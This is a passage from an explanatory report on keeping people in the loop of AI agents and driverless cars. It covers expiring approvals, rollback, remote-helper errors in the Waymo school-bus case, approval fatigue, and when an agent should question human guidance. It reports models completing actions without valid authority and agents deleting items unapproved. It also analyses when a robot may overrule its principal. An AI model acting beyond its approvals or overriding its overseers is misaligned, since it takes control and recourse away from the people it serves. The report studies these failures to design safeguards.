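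A checkpoint may be too old to use. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that designs a battery cooling plate and resumes from a checkpoint made for an earlier shape. Its calculations may be correct but describe the wrong plate. The researchers tested prototypes of some of their safeguards but not the whole framework.

### Undoing a step, and not doing it twice

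Many actions have no built-in undo, but a second action can sometimes reverse their effects. Database researchers have used this idea since 1987 in a method called a saga, which splits a long job into small steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If the job fails, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

For instance, the bakery's agent might merge two accounts by creating a new one, moving the loyalty points to it and closing the old ones. To reverse this, it would reopen the old accounts, move the points back and then delete the new account. If it deleted the new account first, the points would be lost.

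*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether a program can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for those it can't compensate for. Canceling a booking for a fee compensates for it only partly, and a sent email usually can't be compensated for at all. The architecture is a design, and according to the paper, current systems fall furthest short of it on rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

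Some systems leave the model to work out how to undo its own actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model may then choose the wrong compensating action or give it the wrong details. It is safer for a developer to write the compensating actions in advance.

An agent that resumes may also repeat something it has already done. For example, it may send a payment and get an error because the connection dropped. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that such an error doesn't prove that nothing happened. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to the request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the first result instead of acting again.

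Keys expire, so after a long wait an agent should look up what happened before it repeats anything. The business system described in *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) stores keys for 24 hours by default, so it would pay twice if an agent sent a payment on Friday and repeated it with the same key on Monday. IdeaHorizon's agent prepares for that lookup by recording what it intends to submit, submitting it, and then recording the receipt. If the receipt is missing, the record includes a warning not to resubmit, and the agent checks with the outside service.

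Pan and Hou tested their system as a whole on 50 tasks. The same model succeeded 88% of the time with their system and 64% of the time with a conventional interface. But they changed many things at once and did not test pausing or resuming separately, so the gain is only weak evidence that either one helped.

### Approvals that expire

An approval should cover only one exact action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 agent products relied on some form of approval while the agent was running. If an approval names only a session or a tool, the agent can reuse that approval for an action the person never saw.

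*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security flaws that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with hidden additions. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one case, someone rewrote a script after a user had approved it, and the approval still applied to the new version.

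He also tested how five models behave when an approval, or a fact behind it, changes during a task. Under the prompt, they could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often they completed the task without valid authority.

| Model | No signal of the change | Could check the status | Received a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
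| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 17 of 27 | 0 of 23 |

(Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of the requests.)

The three strongest models almost always stopped when they received a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked for changes on its own. A system should therefore tell the agent what has changed during a wait rather than rely on the agent to check.

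In some software, even a perfect model couldn't stop an agent from acting on an outdated approval. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, pauses for approval and then carries out the approved action without rechecking anything or giving the model another turn. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, LangChain made 28 changes whose approval was no longer valid.

His remedy is to check the approval in the same operation that makes the change permanent. The service accepts the change only if the approval is still valid, names that exact action and is based on facts that are still true. If different services hold the approval and the data, the approval becomes a single-use permit that expires. This check refused all 28 changes and added less than a millisecond on average. It was sometimes too strict, refusing harmless changes because an unrelated part of the record had changed. In the bakery, the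 approval to merge two accounts should depend on the customers' names and email addresses, but not on their favorite cake.

### Working while the question is open

In Pan and Hou's design, an agent waiting for approval receives a reference number, works on other tasks and gets a message when the answer arrives. This is safe only for work that makes sense whatever the answer is. The bakery's agent can search for more duplicates over the weekend, but it shouldn't design a mailing list that assumes the accounts will be merged.

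The answer may also cancel work already under way. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give each run of an agent a version number, and only the current version may publish results. If the user changes the plan, anything the old run still produces has no effect. When they replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, no outdated output was published.

### When nobody answers

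Silence can mean that the user agrees, is asleep or never saw the message, so it should never authorize an action that the agent can't undo. In one setting, IdeaHorizon's agent approves most of its own decisions but still waits for a person when it needs a permission or a high-risk confirmation. It also rejects replies that don't clearly match one of the choices it offered. The word "continue" in the inbox experiment shows why this is sensible.

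Waiting forever can do harm too, as with the hotel rate that ends at midnight. When the agent asks a question, it should say what it will do if it hears nothing, and that default should be the option that is easiest to reverse. The user can also decide beforehand, for example by telling the agent to take any refundable room under $200. Unlike silence, such an instruction is consent. If the deadline passes without one, the agent can try a second person and then close the task in a safe state.

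### How to measure a safe wait

Three measures would cover most of this:

- The number of irreversible actions that an agent takes without approval, per 100 waits.
- The share of tasks that it resumes correctly after a delay of minutes, hours or days.
- What it does when no answer comes: stay safe, send a reminder, close the task or go ahead.

The inbox experiment is a small example of the first, with unapproved deletions in 30 of 100 sessions. The closest test of the second is in *ClawForge* (2026), where an agent takes over a half-finished job and has to complete it without repeating anything. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90% of the time and Kimi-K2.5 17%. The agents that failed often started work without checking what was already there, and created a second copy of a task and a calendar event.

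Other benchmarks cover related problems. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts agents on websites with new instructions, and finds that even capable ones often keep acting on old assumptions. *Async-RBench* (2026) has 200 tasks with late, outdated or conflicting results, but the results come from other agents and each run lasts at most 40 minutes. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests whether agents can wait for an event, and includes tasks in which they should do nothing.

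No benchmark appears to test whether an agent resumes correctly when a person answers after hours or days, or what it does when nobody answers.

Both would be fairly easy to build. A test could move the computer's clock forward instead of waiting a week, provided that keys, offers and approvals in the simulation expired on schedule. Each task could come in two versions, like the sound and flawed pairs that Liu and colleagues used. A single important fact would change during the wait in one version, and nothing would change in the other. A third version, with no reply, would show whether the agent treats silence as a yes.

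## Why do human helpers give wrong answers?

An agent can ask for help at the right moment, wait safely and still do harm because the person it asked gave a wrong answer. The best-documented case involves a driverless car and a school bus.

### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

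According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary findings, published on March 3 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car, now stationary, asked its remote helpers, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before a helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

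The car had recognized a doubtful situation, asked about it and stayed where it was, so the harm came from the answer and from the car's acceptance of it. (Whether the car should have refused is a separate question.)

The Safety Board has not determined a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the Board's findings. The helper's answer was clearly wrong, but the Board has not explained why the helper gave it. The preliminary findings don't cover what was on the helper's screen, whether the helper replayed any video, how long the answer took or how many hours the helper had been working. The question also had two parts, so "No" may have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

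School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo has since been testing its cars with the district's buses to learn more about their lighting patterns. A flashing lamp is dark part of the time, so the helper may have made the mistake by glancing at it while it was dark, but nobody has confirmed this.

### The recall and the new federal query

Waymo had already recalled the software in 3,067 cars because some had passed school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of August 2025. When a car had stopped for a bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and drive it on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It finished installing a fix on November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the Oltorf Street case.

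The recall filing does not mention human helpers. The fix keeps a car stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, but it probably has no effect once a helper has told the car there is no such bus.

On November 6, 2026, the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta six more. Opening a query does not establish that the fix failed. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

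Bot Mutiny also notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. No public account gives the number of incidents in which a helper answered a question, so the Oltorf Street case could be rare or one of many. The Safety Board has added a March 25 incident to its investigation, Talk1370 reports. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026, so it may not appear until 2028.

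### Senator Markey's investigation

On February 3, 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions about remote helpers to seven companies. All seven refused to disclose how often helpers intervene. The table shows what they disclosed about licenses and signal delay, which is the time a message takes to travel one way between the car and the helper.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Helpers' driver's licenses |
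|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | US |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | US |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the helper, 80 back | Not reported | US, except for a few people with a disability |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not reported | US |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | US, held for at least three years |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds from US centers, 250 from abroad | Not reported | Philippine licenses for the half of its helpers who work there |
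| Zoox | Not reported | 333 milliseconds | US |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concludes that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold. It also calls Waymo's use of helpers without US licenses an unprecedented risk, because road rules differ between countries.

In its letter to the senator, Waymo disputes the point about distance. Its US centers are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay, so the company argues that the network route matters far more than distance. It compares the delays to the blink of an eye, which takes 100 to 400 milliseconds. It also says it trains its overseas helpers in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, to a US-based team. The senator's staff respond that Waymo's delay is still two-thirds longer for helpers abroad than for those in the US.

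Neither concern explains the Austin case well. The helper was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is shorter. A US license also does little to prevent this mistake, since five human drivers passed the same bus.

Senator Markey had asked each company to describe any crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined to answer, calling the details confidential business information. Its letter is dated February 17, five weeks after the Austin case and two weeks before the Safety Board made the helper's answer public. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote helpers and is working on legislation, according to his office.

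### When does signal delay matter?

A person who drives a car remotely steers using images that are out of date, and each command takes more time to reach the car. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about 15 feet in 300 milliseconds. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay this long can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, Tesla's limit for remote driving, the car travels about 4 feet in that time.

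In remote assistance, the car does its own braking and steering, so the same delay does less harm. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, argues that remote assistance reduces or removes many of the problems that delay and human limits cause in remote driving. The senator's staff found no research or federal standard that defines how much delay is dangerous in remote assistance.

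A limit on signal delay alone would not cover most of the wait. If a helper takes 5 seconds to look and answer, the car gets its reply after 5.3 seconds from a US center and 5.5 seconds from one in the Philippines. A school bus can switch on its lights in less time than that, so an answer that was right for the picture the helper saw may be wrong by the time it reaches the car.

Long interruptions can leave a helper looking at an old scene without realizing it. How bad the worst interruptions are at most companies is unknown. Each answer should include the time of the picture it refers to, so that the car can discard an answer that is too old.

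### A partial view

A remote helper has only what the sensors send, while a driver approaching a school bus can see it slow down, hear the traffic and lean forward to look around an obstacle. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) identifies this physical separation, which network delay makes worse, as a main source of difficulty in operating vehicles remotely. Using recordings of remote driving in Las Vegas, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) finds that delay and the replacement of physical sensations with images affect how remote drivers perceive the road and control the car.

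Both findings are about remote driving. Unlike a remote driver, a helper who only answers questions doesn't need to feel the brakes, but still needs to see the relevant detail. On Oltorf Street, three cars passed between the Waymo car and the bus, and each could have briefly hidden the stop arms.

Users of software agents also have a partial view, because an approval prompt usually shows a command but not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of the study's 290 reports of trouble with agents and files.

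### Arriving in the middle

To answer well, a helper needs situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant things in a scene, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) showed that automation can weaken this awareness. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had more control before the failure kept more situation awareness, and those with less awareness took longer to decide afterward. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that participants had gone from actively working on the task to passively following it.

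Many remote helpers have even less context than those participants, because they have not been following the vehicle. In the process that experts described for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the helper waits for a notification, connects to the vehicle and only then assesses the situation. Waymo's helpers come from a general pool and return to it after each request, usually within seconds. This spares them the tedium of watching cars that need no help, but they start each request without having seen what led to it.

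In Austin, the missing history could have misled a helper. Anyone who connected after the bus had stopped would have seen traffic flowing past it, which normally suggests that a bus is not signaling drivers to stop. A driver who had watched the bus pull up and turn on its lights would have known that the other drivers were breaking the law.

### A question that invites a quick answer

A helper can easily answer "Is this a school bus with active signals?" in a second, but the only options are yes and no, with no "I can't tell." A helper who sees a bus but isn't sure about its lights has to pick one, and either answer suggests more certainty than the helper has.

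The way the cars request help may also encourage quick answers. Waymo says that a car may ask for help as a precaution even when it can confidently proceed, and that it usually resolves the situation before anyone replies. These features are sensible, but helpers end up answering many questions whose answers hardly matter, which could cause the same alarm fatigue as needless confirmation prompts.

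Open questions also have a weakness, because people leave things out of their answers, as the human operators in Ask2Decide often did. When a car in traffic needs help, a short list of specific choices is probably better than a yes-or-no question or a free-text box.

### Fatigue and workload

The example shifts Waymo gives last nine hours. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's work just under seven active hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes. All three companies let tired helpers stop work. Their letters don't show whether helpers make more mistakes late in a shift than early on, though the companies' records of every session should make this easy to calculate.

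The best figures on declining attention come from software. The software vendor Hyrax describes a test by Anthropic in which people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The number of prompts may matter more than the hours worked, because with each harmless prompt, users come to expect that the next will be harmless too.

Time pressure makes this worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. Waymo judges its helpers on correctness and handling time. The San Francisco blackout showed that the company needs quick answers, but a helper who feels judged on speed has a reason not to rewind the video.

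### Trusting the machine's work

Mistakes are hard to find when the rest of the work looks good. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. The study recorded their actions, their eye movements, physical signs such as stress responses, and how confident they said they were.

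Participants who missed a hidden defect were often highly confident. Some made only general checks that could not have revealed it, while others saw evidence of it but misread it. So a helper's confidence is poor evidence that an answer is right, and even a careful helper may check the wrong thing.

More information doesn't necessarily help people catch an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a detailed display of every step missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display reduced the time participants spent finding errors.

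### Approval by habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic sees this as a sign that review can become a habit, a problem it calls approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

The 97% approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. To tell the two apart, researchers have to know which prompts were dangerous.

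Anthropic's test supplied that information. People blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), Hyrax reports, while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%).

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was replacing most manual approvals with the classifier. Testers may also be less careful than people whose own files are at stake. But real users would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to close the gap.

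These numbers matter for the threshold rule, in which *h* is the chance that the helper is right. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time, so a developer might set *h* to 0.99. But *h* was about 0.14 on the dangerous commands, where the agent most needs a check.

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make people review an agent's actions more carefully. The survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers how they work with coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of more incidents were no more careful. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of seven types of action.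 These rates are self-reported, and few people would exaggerate their carelessness, so the true rates may be higher.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. Human review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports about agents and files, and 80 of those 105 involved automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* explains that users accept the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These are reports of problems, so they don't show how often automatic approval works well.

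### How to measure helper error

None of the seven companies gave an error rate for its helpers in its letter to the senator. There are three practical ways to estimate one, and each misses something.

**Seeded test cases** are requests that a company mixes into the normal queue, already knowing the correct answers. Anthropic's 1,053 dangerous commands are an example. The cases have to look ordinary, or helpers will recognize them and take extra care. They must also include rare but serious situations, because a helper who does well on traffic cones may still misread a school bus.

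Small error rates take many test cases to measure. If helpers answer *n* cases without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that their true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Answering 300 cases without a mistake shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 100, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 cases. A company can collect that many across its whole team, but would struggle to do so for each person and each type of question.

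In **later review**, someone checks real answers afterward, without time pressure and with the full recording. Waymo, Tesla and May Mobility describe doing this. Random sampling catches few rare mistakes, though. If helpers give 10,000 answers a day and 10 are wrong, a reviewer who checks a random 2% will find about one mistake every five days. Reviewers can work more efficiently by starting with answers that contradicted the car's own assessment or came unusually fast.

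A reviewer who sees only the helper's pictures may repeat the helper's mistake, so independent evidence is valuable. In Austin, cameras on the buses provided it. Koopman notes that this is why most reports came from Austin, while in Atlanta someone had to see the incident happen. A company that relied on complaints could wrongly conclude that its helpers do better in Atlanta.

**Agreement between helpers** needs no known answer. The company gives the same recording to two people and compares their replies. Simple agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common. Two people who each approve 97% of prompts at random, without reading any, will agree 0.97² + 0.03², or 94.2%, of the time. A standard measure named Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

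kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two people agree on 95% of prompts, kappa is (0.95 − 0.942) ÷ 0.058, or about 0.14. Even high agreement doesn't prove the answers are right, since a bad camera angle can mislead everyone in the same way.

Whatever the method, a company should count the two kinds of mistake separately. A helper who wrongly says that a bus is inactive may cause a child's death, while the opposite mistake only delays the passenger briefly.

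### Better questions

The Austin question could become three:

- What kind of vehicle is this?
- Are its red lights flashing?
- Is a stop arm out?

Separate questions about the lights and the stop arm would make the helper check each one, and a reviewer could later see which of them the helper had misread. Both questions would offer "can't tell" as an answer, and the car would stay put unless the answers clearly allowed it to go.

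For the few questions where one wrong answer is much more dangerous than the other, the car can ask two helpers and move only if both say it may move. If each misses an active bus 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in 0.25% of cases. If each also mistakes an inactive bus for an active one 5% of the time, the car will wait needlessly in almost 10% of those cases. That much extra waiting is reasonable near a school bus, but not at every traffic cone. Asking a second helper will reduce errors less if both see the same poor picture.

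In software, a better prompt describes what a command would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares existing designs and finds that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users essentially guessing. Some products explain why an action is risky or show what would change in a file, but most prompts in everyday use show a raw command on one line. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

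People may pay more attention when an agent asks them fewer, larger questions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its permission prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts. That is likely part of the explanation, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to ask for a change.

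An agent can also send fewer cases to people by better choosing which ones need review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems that were almost equally accurate without help. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Classifiers such as Anthropic's can take over much of the routine checking, but not all of it, because only the user knows what the task was. A command that is harmless in general can still be unwanted. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for example, described agents that stayed within the files they had permission to use but did more than anyone had asked.

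### Replay, training and time limits

Waymo's helpers can already rewind the video, but a car could also attach the last ten seconds to any question about a bus, a police officer or a collision. The clip would show the helper what happened before the question, including whether the lights had been flashing and whether the bus had just pulled up. Watching it could delay the answer by up to ten seconds. Waymo could measure the benefit by giving the clip to half of its helpers and comparing their results on seeded cases with those of the other half.

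A helper could also use information from outside the car. Koopman points out that online tracking software shows where school buses are. A note on the screen that a bus was due at that stop would have made the helper less likely to answer "No".

Training probably works best when it uses real mistakes. May Mobility turns each poorly handled request into a simulation for further training, and Waymo trains its helpers on recorded events. Waymo also sends each request only to a helper who has passed a test for that type of question, and it retrains all helpers every six months. If Waymo followed these rules on January 12, the helper in Michigan who gave the wrong answer had passed the relevant test.

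The way a company treats mistakes affects how many it hears about. When a helper makes a mistake, Waymo immediately suspends their certification until they complete further training. This protects passengers in the short term but may discourage helpers from reporting their own errors. Aurora investigates what led to an error, including faults in its software tools, and has a policy against retaliation for reporting safety concerns. The companies don't publish enough to show which approach works better.

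Limits on working time should consider the number of requests a person has answered as well as the hours worked. If attention falls as sharply after 50 prompts as it did in Anthropic's test, a helper may need to change tasks long before a shift ends. The test did not show whether a break restores attention, but this would be simple to find out with more seeded cases.

A deadline should never push a helper to guess. When time runs out, the car should stay stopped if that is safe, and the question should go to someone else. The answer should also expire, because "No" describes the bus only at the moment the helper looked.

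## When should an agent question the guidance it receives?

When a helper gives a wrong answer, the agent may be the last safeguard, and an agent that always obeys will repeat the mistake. But an agent that overrules people whenever it disagrees will sometimes do so when they are right, and they may have no way to stop it.

One compromise is for the agent to immediately follow any advice to stop, wait or leave something alone. It would follow advice to do something that could cause serious harm only if its other evidence fits the advice, or after more support arrives. The agent can still be wrong to refuse, but it disobeys only by doing less than a person asked, never by taking a risky action that someone has forbidden.

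### Weighing an answer against the evidence

Suppose a self-driving car has stopped for a school bus and estimates a 90% chance that the bus is loading children. It escalates to a human helper who is right 97% of the time, and the helper says the bus is not loading.

In 1,000 such cases, the bus would be loading in 900, and the helper would wrongly say "no" in 27 of those. In the other 100, the helper would rightly say "no" 97 times. The car would therefore receive 124 "no" answers, and the bus would be loading in 27 of those cases, or about 22%. A "no" from the helper lowers the chance that the bus is loading from 90% to about 22%, which is still too high for the car to go safely.

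If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is loading is below 1%. At 22%, going is on average 22 times as bad as waiting. A car that always obeyed this helper would do about 3.6 times as badly per bus, on average, as one that never asked and always waited.

If a second helper also says "no", and the two helpers make mistakes independently, the chance falls to about 0.9% and the car may go.

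Suppose the car is 99.5% sure that the bus is not loading, but the helper says it is. The helper's answer raises the chance that the bus is loading to only 14%, so the helper is probably wrong. But 14% is far above 1%, so the car should still stop. The same calculation for other starting probabilities gives the following rules.

| Car's own estimate that the bus is loading | What the car should do |
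|---|---|
| Below 0.03% | Go, even if one helper says the bus is loading |
| 0.03% to 1% | Go, unless a helper says the bus is loading |
| 1% to 25% | Wait, unless a helper says the bus is not loading |
| 25% to 91% | Wait, unless two independent helpers say the bus is not loading |
| Above 91% | Wait, even if two helpers say the bus is not loading |

The car trusts the helper equally in every row. It treats "stop" and "go" differently only because a wrong "go" does more harm than a wrong "stop", and it would treat them the same if the harms were equal. On a railway crossing, moving off is the cautious choice, so the car should question "stop" more readily than "go".

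The calculation also needs accurate inputs. If an overconfident car puts its estimate at 99.9% when 90% would be accurate, even three independent helpers who disagree can't overturn it. An overall accuracy figure for the helpers can be just as misleading. If they recognize only 80% of loading buses but are right about 97% of buses that aren't loading, a single "no" lowers the chance that the bus is loading only from 90% to 65%.

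### When a second opinion adds little

The second "no" was so valuable because the two helpers' mistakes were independent. In practice, both would probably watch the same video. Suppose that for 1% of loading buses, the video completely hides the signals, so every helper says "no", and that the helpers' other mistakes are independent. Each helper still recognizes 97% of loading buses, but two "no" answers now leave a 9% chance that the bus is loading. Even if many more helpers watch that video and say "no", the chance can't fall below about 8%.

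Asking two people the same question can also do this damage. Both may answer the wrong half of the two-part question from the Austin case, for example.

The car can get a more independent opinion by sending pictures from another camera or a later moment, wording the question differently, or consulting another kind of source, such as the school district's bus-tracking software. The second helper shouldn't see the first one's answer or the car's own estimate. Someone who reads "the car is 90% sure that this bus is loading" may just agree, and the company would then count the car's opinion twice.

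### The theory of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies whether a robot should follow orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In the paper's model, the person gives an order in each round and the robot decides whether to follow it. Both want the same result, but only the person knows how much each feature of a result matters. An action's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its importance.

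The person tends to order good actions but sometimes slips. The probability of ordering a given action is proportional to

exp(value ÷ β)

where β measures how erratic the person is. If two actions are worth 4 and 2, a person with β = 2 orders the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 0.5 does so 98% of the time.

The robot estimates from past orders what the person cares about, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate. The researchers compare two quantities:

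- Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order.
- The autonomy advantage is the average value of what the robot does, minus the average value of what the person ordered.

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, because it never does better than its orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that has a correct model and makes the best use of past orders never does worse on average than an obedient one. The best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The more erratic the person, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly because each order carries less information about what the person wants.

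Obeying is always one of the robot's options, so if it judges its options correctly, having others can't make it do worse on average. The important question is what happens when it misjudges them.

Suppose the bakery's owner tells her agent which courier to book. The agent assumes that she cares only about price and speed, and prefers cheaper and faster couriers. One day she picks a courier who is both slower and more expensive than another. No trade-off between price and speed could explain this, so the agent treats her choice as a mistake and books the other courier. But she is sending a three-tier wedding cake, and the courier she chose has a van with a flat floor. The agent has no feature for keeping a cake upright, so it will wrongly overrule her whenever that matters.

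The paper's simulations, with ten possible actions per round and invented preferences, show the same pattern. A robot whose model leaves out features the person cares about obeys too little, and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Including irrelevant features makes the robot obey more than it needs to, but it still does better than one that always obeys. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore err toward including too many features.

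The researchers also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something:

1. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which was ten orders in the simulation.
2. For each order, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, and checks whether it would then choose the same action.
3. With a complete model, the answer should almost always be yes, because nearly any single order makes sense for somebody.
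4. If the answer is often no, the robot goes on obeying. Otherwise it begins to use its own judgment.

The test estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, which picks the preferences that make the observed orders most probable. The paper proves that a robot using this method obeys a person's first order whenever any robot of this general type would. In the simulation, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did no harm to the others. It would work less well for a feature that rarely matters. If the bakery sells one wedding cake a month, the agent is unlikely to learn from ten ordinary orders that its model is incomplete.

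The theory supports questioning orders in principle, but it covers only part of what agents face. Most of its results assume that one round doesn't affect the next, so a mistake never does lasting damage. It also treats the person's mistakes as random, whereas a helper with a bad camera angle may make the same mistake every time. Finally, it deals with what the person wants, but a helper who misreads a bus's lights wants the same thing as the car and is wrong about a fact.

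An agent may have better evidence than its helper about a fact, such as whether a street lies in a certain postcode, and should say so when they disagree. It rarely has better evidence about what the helper wants. If the owner insists on a slow, expensive courier, the agent may ask why, but it should then make the booking.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean toward obedience for now. Their two opening examples fit the compromise described above. A car that is going too fast in snow should let its owner take over to make it safer, but it shouldn't let a child make it more dangerous by accidentally switching it to manual driving.

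### When two authorities disagree

Sometimes neither option is more cautious than the other, and there is no time to weigh the evidence. On the night of July 1, 2002, a passenger jet from Moscow and a cargo jet were on a collision course at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. Each had an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and gives the crew an instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

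In the last minute, the system told the passenger jet's crew to climb, but an air traffic controller in Zürich told them to descend. They obeyed the controller. The cargo jet's crew obeyed their own system's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board, 52 of them children.

The controller was working alone at two stations, with his main radar system and telephones under maintenance. He didn't know the onboard systems had given instructions. He repeated his order and told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

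The onboard system's plan would have worked if both crews had followed it, but the two crews followed different plans. Better judgment might not have prevented this, because each crew's safe choice depended on what the other would do. A fixed rule for which plan takes precedence solves that problem by making both crews' choices predictable.

The pilots had no clear rule for what to do when the controller and the onboard system gave conflicting instructions. One manual described the onboard system as a backup to air traffic control, which suggested that the controller came first. The passenger jet's own manual stressed the controller's role in one passage and forbade maneuvers against the onboard system in another. Confusion over the same kind of conflict had almost caused a collision between two Japanese airliners the year before. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization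 changed its rules to put the onboard system first.

The onboard system has one narrow job, for which it has fresher information than the controller, so the new rule doesn't mean that pilots should generally trust machines over people. The controller directs the aircraft again once the danger has passed. US guidance also lets pilots depart from the system's instructions if following them would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft and are certain of staying clear of it.

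Driverless cars need a similar order of precedence, set for each task. For example, a helper's "go" shouldn't switch off the automatic braking that protects a pedestrian, and a police officer's hand signal should outrank a traffic light. The car also has to tell the helper what it is doing. The controller at Überlingen kept repeating his order partly because nobody had told him about the conflicting one.

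### When guidance expires

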